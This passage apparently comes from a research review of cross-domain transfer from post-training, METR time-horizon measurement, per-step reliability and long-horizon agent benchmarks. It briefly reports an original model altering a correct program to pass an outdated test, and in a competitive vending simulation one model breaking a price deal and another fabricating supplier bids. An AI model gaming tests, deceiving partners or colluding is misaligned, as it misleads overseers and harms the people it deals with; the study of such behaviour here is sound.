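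Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, compared runs by the original and trained models on the same tasks to find what had changed. They found that the original model made similar mistakes in both fields. In a scheduling task, it correctly noted that every course had to be at second-year level, then added a first-year course while fixing an overloaded semester. In a programming task, it wrote a correct program, then changed it to pass a test that still expected the old behaviour. In both cases, the original model fixed an immediate problem in a way that defeated the original goal, and the trained model avoided the mistake.

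Measurements across all 731 pairs of SWE-Bench Pro runs are consistent with these examples. The share of runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. It also spent less effort rereading information. Ritchie and colleagues describe the common skill as "goal-directed execution", which means choosing sensible intermediate goals, keeping track of the situation, remembering the original requirements and checking the result. They treat this as a hypothesis, since greater persistence or better use of tools could account for part of the gain.

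This is better evidence of far transfer than the coding experiment, but the two kinds of work had much in common. The office tasks included work in a command-line environment, and both kinds required an agent to use tools, read files and produce something that a program could check. The training also gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, habits that could help with almost any agent task. The researchers did not train a copy on an equal amount of software work, so the transfer ratio is unknown.

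Training a model to judge answers in one subject can also improve its judgment in another. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick a correct solution from several candidates, one copy on mathematics and another on code. On code, the mathematics-trained copy gained about 1.7 points, 0.82 times the code-trained copy's gain of 2.1, though differences this small are uncertain. On mathematics, the code-trained copy gained 0.51 and 0.39 times as much as the mathematics-trained copy in two competitions, and the ratio was slightly below zero in a third. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that software tests are a less reliable measure of correctness than checks of mathematical answers. Training can therefore carry over better from one subject than from another, even when answers in both can be checked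 automatically.

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer between subjects with even less in common. Training a model to choose the better of two possible next actions in simulated household tasks also improved its scores on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The training probably strengthened a habit of comparing alternatives that helped the model use its existing knowledge better, since household tasks can hardly have taught it any science.

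### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, the office-work model had learned to imitate 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. The experiment can't show which stage improved its software engineering, and some of the useful habits may have come from Kimi. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined imitation and reinforcement learning separately.

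They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind:

| Kind of test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
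|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but supervised training made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after supervised training, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 70.0.

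Huan and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' word choices. Asked to write a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning produced only 14 tokens that ranked differently in the original model's predictions. The supervised copy produced 158, including many words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that suit a long calculation but not an email. Reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts, whereas supervised training pushes it towards text it might never have written, and the effects of that push can spread to requests unrelated to mathematics.

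An earlier study by Chu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. As Mehta and colleagues summarise it, reinforcement learning carried over to new rules and new visual settings, while supervised training led models to memorise their examples. In one test, the models learned an arithmetic card game in which the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and then had to play with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. A model that has learned to do the arithmetic can adapt to the new values, but one that has learned what solutions usually look like is likely to make mistakes.

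Huan and colleagues' results still leave the amount of transfer uncertain. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The supervised copies improved by about as much on this test, so the original model may have struggled to give answers in the required format. The score on a medical test rose by only 2.6 points. The researchers also publish a "Transferability Index", which divides the relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. This index is not the transfer ratio, because they trained no copy directly on the other tasks.

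### New skills or old ones

Reinforcement learning may disturb other skills so little because it adds little that is new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. If so, apparent transfer from mathematics may largely be better use of skills learned in pretraining.

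They tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A measure called pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. It then has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, the model looks far more capable on a single attempt, even though the original model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

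Across several model families, models trained with RLVR solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved in 256 attempts. The model got better at problems it could already solve often, but could no longer solve some that it had solved only occasionally. Results were similar on programming and on problems with images.

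A model might reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one set of school problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 they examined. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Yin and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Training on 1,000 everyday requests raised the model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and training on 5,000 raised it only to 79.2. Just 4.4% of the requests in the full set concerned mathematics, which is too little to have taught the model much, so most of the improvement must have come from better use of what it already knew. Better formatting can't explain all of the improvement, because errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of the problems,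 while badly formatted answers accounted for only 1.8% to begin with.

Other results count against Yue and colleagues' findings. On three years of AIME problems combined, Yin and colleagues' trained models beat the original for every number of attempts up to 32. At 32 attempts, the model trained on mathematics solved 38.9% of the problems and the original solved 33.3%. But this lead shrank as attempts increased, from almost twice the original's score with one attempt to only 17% higher with 32. On the 2026 problems alone, the original was already ahead by 32 attempts. Since Yue and colleagues often saw the original overtake the trained model at larger numbers of attempts, 32 may be too few to settle the question.

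The form of the training may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues about training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment could produce new abilities. They also found that supervised training on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a smaller model could solve. Together with Huan and colleagues' results, this suggests that imitation can add more new skills than reinforcement learning but is more likely to damage existing ones.

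The distinction between old and new skills becomes less useful for long tasks, because a model that can already do every step may still almost never complete the whole task. Suppose a task has 40 steps, all of which must succeed, and the original model succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It would complete the task about once in 7,500 runs, so even 256 attempts would give it only a 3% chance of completing it at least once. If training raises the success rate to 98% per step, the model completes the task 45% of the time.

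Making many attempts also helps little without a way to recognise the good one. A programmer can run 256 versions of a program through tests, but a company can't try 256 marketing strategies and keep the one that worked. On judgement tasks, raising the chance of success on the first attempt therefore makes a model more capable, even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the skill came from. Their argument matters more for forecasting how long such gains can continue.

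Mehta and colleagues' results with Kimi K2.7 Code could mean that training gave the model new abilities or that it made existing ones more reliable. The trained model solved five of the 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, while the original solved none, which looks like a new ability. But each version had only one attempt at each task, so the original might have solved some of the same tasks with more attempts. The model's many near-misses on DeepSWE also suggest that it often needed reliability more than new knowledge. To find out, researchers would have to give the original model hundreds of attempts at agent tasks, and each attempt can take hours.

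### Frontier models and projects of weeks

None of these experiments used a leading company's most capable model. Most used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and several of those had only been pretrained, which leaves many useful habits for further training to bring out. Kimi K2.7 Code is much larger and had already been trained extensively in programming, so its gains are evidence that more of this training can still help. But 1,700 tasks is a small amount of practice, and the benefits can run out quickly. In the office-work experiment, second and third passes through the same 363 tasks brought no improvement and eventually made the model worse.

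It is also uncertain how well separately trained skills combine, which matters for projects that need several at once. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one student model, Qwen3-8B, using a different teacher model for each skill. In one case the student improved on every test of programming and of reading long documents, but did no better than before on programming tasks that required reading long documents. Improving at each skill therefore doesn't guarantee improving at tasks that combine them. Reinforcement learning on combined tasks might work better than this form of learning from teachers.

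SWE-Marathon comes closest to testing long projects. Experts estimate that its largest tasks would take a person up to 400 hours, or ten working weeks. But the agent gets at most ten hours and a fixed description of what to build, and a computer can check the result. In most projects of that length, the aims change along the way and other people have to supply information or approval. No experiment described here compared two copies of a model on such a project after training only one of them on mathematics or short programming tasks.

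## Task length as a measure, and how it differs between domains

Without an experiment of that kind, most of the evidence about long tasks comes from testing finished models, as METR does for its time horizons. These results can show how fast models are improving in different fields and how far one field is behind another, but they can't isolate the effect of training in mathematics. The lag and plateau hypotheses make different predictions about both the rates of improvement and the gaps between fields.

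### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

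If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For two people who took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, separately for each agent. With length counted in doublings, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

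ln(odds of failure) = β × log₂(t/h)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding, so odds of 1 mean an even chance. A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar ones get less weight, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

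On METR's original tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would complete 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. An 80% chance of success means odds of failure of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bringing the odds down from 1 to 0.25 takes ln 4/0.6 = 2.3 halvings of the task's length, which is a factor of about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 48 minutes for this agent.

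A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average, and the rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

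Because METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A 99% horizon would be even harder to estimate. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original work, estimates that it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

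### The half-life model

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate would decay exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be a half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, so doubling the length would square the success rate. The 80% horizon would be about a third (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) of the 50% horizon.

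The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio of about a quarter lies between the two predictions. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the models predict these success rates:

| Task length | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
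| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

The predictions of the half-life model and the logistic curve are close for short tasks, but at 40 hours they differ by a factor of more than 100. Under the half-life model, very long projects are practically impossible until the failure rate falls, whereas under the logistic curve an agent occasionally completes a project ten times as long as its horizon.

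A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps in which any failure ruined the whole, and it would also suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would have given 6%. Ord warned that this slower decline could come from averaging over people of different ability.

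Ord later changed his mind about AI agents, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate appeared to decline, so agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones.

The better fit doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curve, as Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half a 90% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. A single half-life of one hour would give 25% and 6% for the two longer lengths. The overall success rate falls more slowly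 because the easier tasks account for nearly all the successes at four hours, even though the hourly risk within each task stays constant.

Tasks of the same length seem to differ considerably in how hard they are for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, the repeated attempts all passed or all failed. If length alone determined the chance of success, they would have expected about 60%.

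Zhao also tested whether steps stay equally hard as a task gets longer. He gave two open reasoning models an artificial task in which a program could check each step, then asked for twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models did the early steps, which both versions shared, less accurately in the longer version. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in that version's prompt. The first hour of a ten-hour project may therefore be harder for an agent than the same work given as a separate one-hour task. Neither column of the table is a safe guide to projects far longer than those METR has tested.

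### Differences between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond METR's own tasks to nine existing benchmarks, and used a separate method for self-driving cars. Many of the benchmarks had only an overall published score for each model. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, given estimates of how long each question takes a person.

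In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

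The lag hypothesis predicts a constant delay at the same rate of growth. But METR had very few benchmarks with short horizons, and two or three years of data can't show whether computer use would catch up or level off. The cause of the delay is also unclear. One benchmark's designers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better mathematical reasoning would not obviously fix. But models also did poorly on a second benchmark that let them read the text of web pages, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

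Self-driving improved much more slowly, with the horizon of Tesla's system doubling about every 20 months. While the horizon for software doubled every four months, driving fell behind by a further factor of about five each year. This shows that fast progress in language models doesn't mean AI in general is improving as fast. It isn't evidence against transfer from mathematics, because Tesla trains a separate system on driving.

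In other cases, length hardly predicted difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Calling this a 16-hour horizon would be misleading, because a question about a long film may require no more steps than one about a short clip. The price of freelance programming jobs didn't predict success either, although a higher price should usually mean more work. METR excluded a benchmark from its main comparison if doubling task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models.

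Later results have made the differences between fields look larger. In January 2026, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work. If that holds, many jobs don't have a meaningful time horizon, and a forecaster can't predict when AI will be able to do them by simply adding two years to the software trend.

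### The November 2026 update

METR's more recent figures for software show faster growth. The original analysis, from March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number taking eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on LessWrong. METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the new tasks and to chance, so some of the apparent speed depends on which tasks are in the set.

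By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added much longer tasks, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. If the old slope of 0.6 still applied, the corresponding 80% horizon would be about five and a half hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

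METR also gave models more open-ended tasks related to AI research, including the request for new evaluations, which produced no design that its staff considered useful. But Newsroom America also quotes METR's ratings, which put newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would choose to use. The lack of useful designs fits all three hypotheses, but the improved ratings are some evidence that models have not already reached a plateau.

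The ratings can't show whether judgement is improving as quickly as programming, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of the judgement tasks.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

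Some critics accept that task length is worth measuring but doubt that METR has enough data. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that included only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar tasks.

A few tasks can change METR's estimates a lot. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from five AI research tasks. METR thinks the scores were probably legitimate, because Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks and the model was also unusually good at similar work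 elsewhere.

A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* replied that the exponential trend rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets, not just on the tasks the post discusses. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, because METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, and an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon is only one doubling, or about four months of progress. It's a weaker defence of any claim that progress has recently sped up, because that claim depends on the newest models and the longest tasks.

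The human times are also less certain than they look in the charts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate. METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of about 3. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR can't rule out no change.

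ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the final results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all task lengths equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

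If METR's overestimates of task length grow with the length of the task, they would make the trend look steeper. Suppose the best horizon really rose from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and the short ones not at all, the horizon would appear to have reached sixteen hours, which is four doublings, or one every three months. This is possible because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raised a related possible bias, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but the public data can't show whether it did.

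More timing would help, but it's expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates that having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a 27-hour horizon today would be followed within weeks by models with horizons beyond 32 hours.

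The lack of long tasks matters most for forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four fitted equally well. Under steady exponential growth, models would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the range is mid-2028 to early 2032. One argument for a rising rate is that an AI that could do everything a person can would have an unlimited horizon, which growth at a fixed rate never reaches. But the data provide little evidence of how quickly the rate would rise. Kwa notes that in one prominent forecasting model, changing the parameter that controls this can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

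### Tasks that a program can score

Another objection is that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult, which more timing wouldn't fix. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticised the tasks as unrealistic and objected to readers treating the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a test of whether the result is right. Programmers often have to find out what the customer wants, work with other people's undocumented code, and decide when the result is good enough.

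Developers can also use RLVR on any task that a program can score. Kwa says that to completely avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would therefore have to build more realistic training settings than the AI companies do. The horizon chart mostly measures V(t), the level of performance on verifiable tasks, which could keep rising under all three hypotheses.

METR doesn't dispute most of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. METR's defence is that the chart measures the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, and that growth in other fields has also been exponential where anyone has been able to measure it. This is a reasonable defence of the trend but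 not of the task lengths themselves. Naam compared the benchmark trend with company figures for work that employees actually delegate, and those tasks are much shorter. Kwa adds that some jobs aren't worth handing over until AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that halving the number of times a person has to step in may not halve the work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

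### Whether an hour is always the same unit

Even with a perfect set of tasks, it would be unclear what an hour measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but there is no reason to think that going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. If so, the claim that AI is improving exponentially depends as much on the choice of scale as on AI itself.

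Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task in METR's data from which models passed it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. The two were closely related overall, but tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An increase from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore reflected much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

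They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The flat region therefore doesn't explain METR's steady trend, and the horizons may measure general skill at METR's tasks better than they measure task length. This doesn't fully resolve Lewis's objection, since the ability scale has no natural unit either. But it does support using the chart more modestly, to predict which software tasks agents will complete next year. That requires knowing roughly which tasks are harder than others, but not whether each step in difficulty is the same size.

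Comparisons between fields are less reliable. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from Epoch AI, notes that the best systems of the time could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read, yet failed more than half of a set of computer tasks that people typically finished in under two minutes. An hour of human reading and an hour of human computer use are therefore not equally hard for AI. If computer use is "50 times behind" mathematics, that figure compares how long the tasks take people, not how much a model would have to improve to close the gap.

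For projects of months or years, even the human work that AI is being compared with becomes unclear. METR counts only work that people can't easily divide into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. Most projects that take people months also involve colleagues. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR's tasks can't answer this because none of them involves interacting with another person.

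## Planning and long real-world work

Even on a solo project, a worker can make a mistake on one of many easy steps, lose track of the project's purpose, or stick to a plan that has stopped working. A measure of capability in hours of work doesn't distinguish between these failures, and practice at mathematics and programming might reduce one without reducing the others.

Execution means carrying out many steps without error. The only difficulty in typing 3,000 handwritten meter readings into a spreadsheet is execution. The plan never changes and there is nothing to remember from one reading to the next, but few people would get all 3,000 right.

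Keeping track means remembering a goal and earlier information over time. When a copy editor checks a long novel for consistency, each correction is simple, and missing one doesn't spoil the rest. The hard part is noticing on page 480 that a character now described as an only child had a brother on page 12.

Replanning is changing course when feedback arrives late or could mean several things. The owner of a young orchard might make only one important decision a year and have little history to keep track of. But frost, poor soil or last winter's pruning could each explain a bad crop, and testing each guess takes another year.

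### Reliability over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error ruins the task, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Half of all runs succeed when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This is the half-life model again, counted in steps instead of minutes. At 99% accuracy per step, half of the runs reach about 69 steps, and at 99.9% they reach about 693. The nine-point gain from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps, while the gain of less than one point from 99% to 99.9% adds 624.

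That second improvement would barely raise scores on a benchmark of short questions, so progress could seem to be slowing while the length of feasible tasks grew tenfold. The same arithmetic applies to transfer. If training on mathematics cut an agent's error rate in office work from 2% to 1% per step, the change would look trivial on single steps but would double the length of job the agent could finish with a 50% success rate.

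To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right, but when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain an error.

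To find out why the models became less accurate over successive turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length alone had little effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes when the earlier answers included their own mistakes. This is possibly because pretraining teaches models to produce likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a list full of errors is another error.

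Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, which would help with many kinds of work. But these models also discard their earlier reasoning between turns, which could make them less sensitive to old mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped the other models too, so part of the improvement may come from how the software manages the text rather than from a trained skill.

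Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5, then the best model, managed 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made an error about once in 9,750 steps and Claude about once in 1,940, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step produced a fivefold difference in length. They caution that success at this task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient, since real steps vary in difficulty and a job can have several good plans.

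The formula no longer holds when an agent can correct its errors. Suppose an agent breaks something in 1% of its steps, and each later step has a 20% chance of fixing it. Over a long run, something is broken about 5% of the time (0.01/0.21). So about 95% of runs end with nothing broken, whether they last 200 steps or 20,000. Without correction, only 13% of 200-step runs would end that way.

This works only for mistakes the agent can notice and undo. If one mistake in ten is permanent, such as a payment to a fraudulent supplier, half of all runs will contain a permanent mistake by step 693. Mistakes in judgement tasks are also harder to notice, so an agent's raw error rate matters more there.

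### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts more weight on keeping track of information. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, bargaining with suppliers and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to exploit the agent and some deliveries are late. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

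A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test. The model writes 60 to 100 million tokens, but the harness limits its context to 69,000 at a time, roughly a thousandth of the total. It therefore has to rely on notes and reminders it writes for itself. If it doesn't record a supplier's trick in March, it may fall for the same trick in June.

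On an earlier leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an average balance of $7,204, followed by GPT-5.4 with $6,144. The best models could keep a business going but weren't much good at improving it. They used their tools consistently for the whole year and got low prices from suppliers, but Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly nine times Sonnet's balance.

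In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a version in which models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes three models that ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because rivals affect how much a machine can earn.

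The balance also doesn't show how the models made their money. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A real supplier who discovered this might stop selling to the company or sue it, perhaps more than a year later. A simulation that stops after twelve months and counts only money can reward a strategy that would fail over a longer period.

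Vending-Bench is a weaker test of replanning. If a price is too high, sales drop within days, and the agent can try another price with little loss. The simulator also calculates the score automatically, so developers could train models with RLVR on similar simulations. A higher balance might then come from near transfer from other simulated shops, and wouldn't show that the model could manage a project whose results take a year to appear.

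### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish data on the work their employees hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to sort researchers' requests by how long a person would need to do them, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

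This analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly completed 40 of 100 tasks, clearly failed 40, and left 20 in doubt, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Doubtful outcomes are probably more common in judgement tasks, so the published rates may reflect performance on easily checked work more than on work that requires judgement.

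A follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, estimated how often agents finished a task with no human intervention at all. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also varied widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Verifiability alone does not seem to explain the gap, since programmers can test code. Monitoring may be easier because it mostly involves comparing measurements with known signs of trouble, while serving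 code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter.

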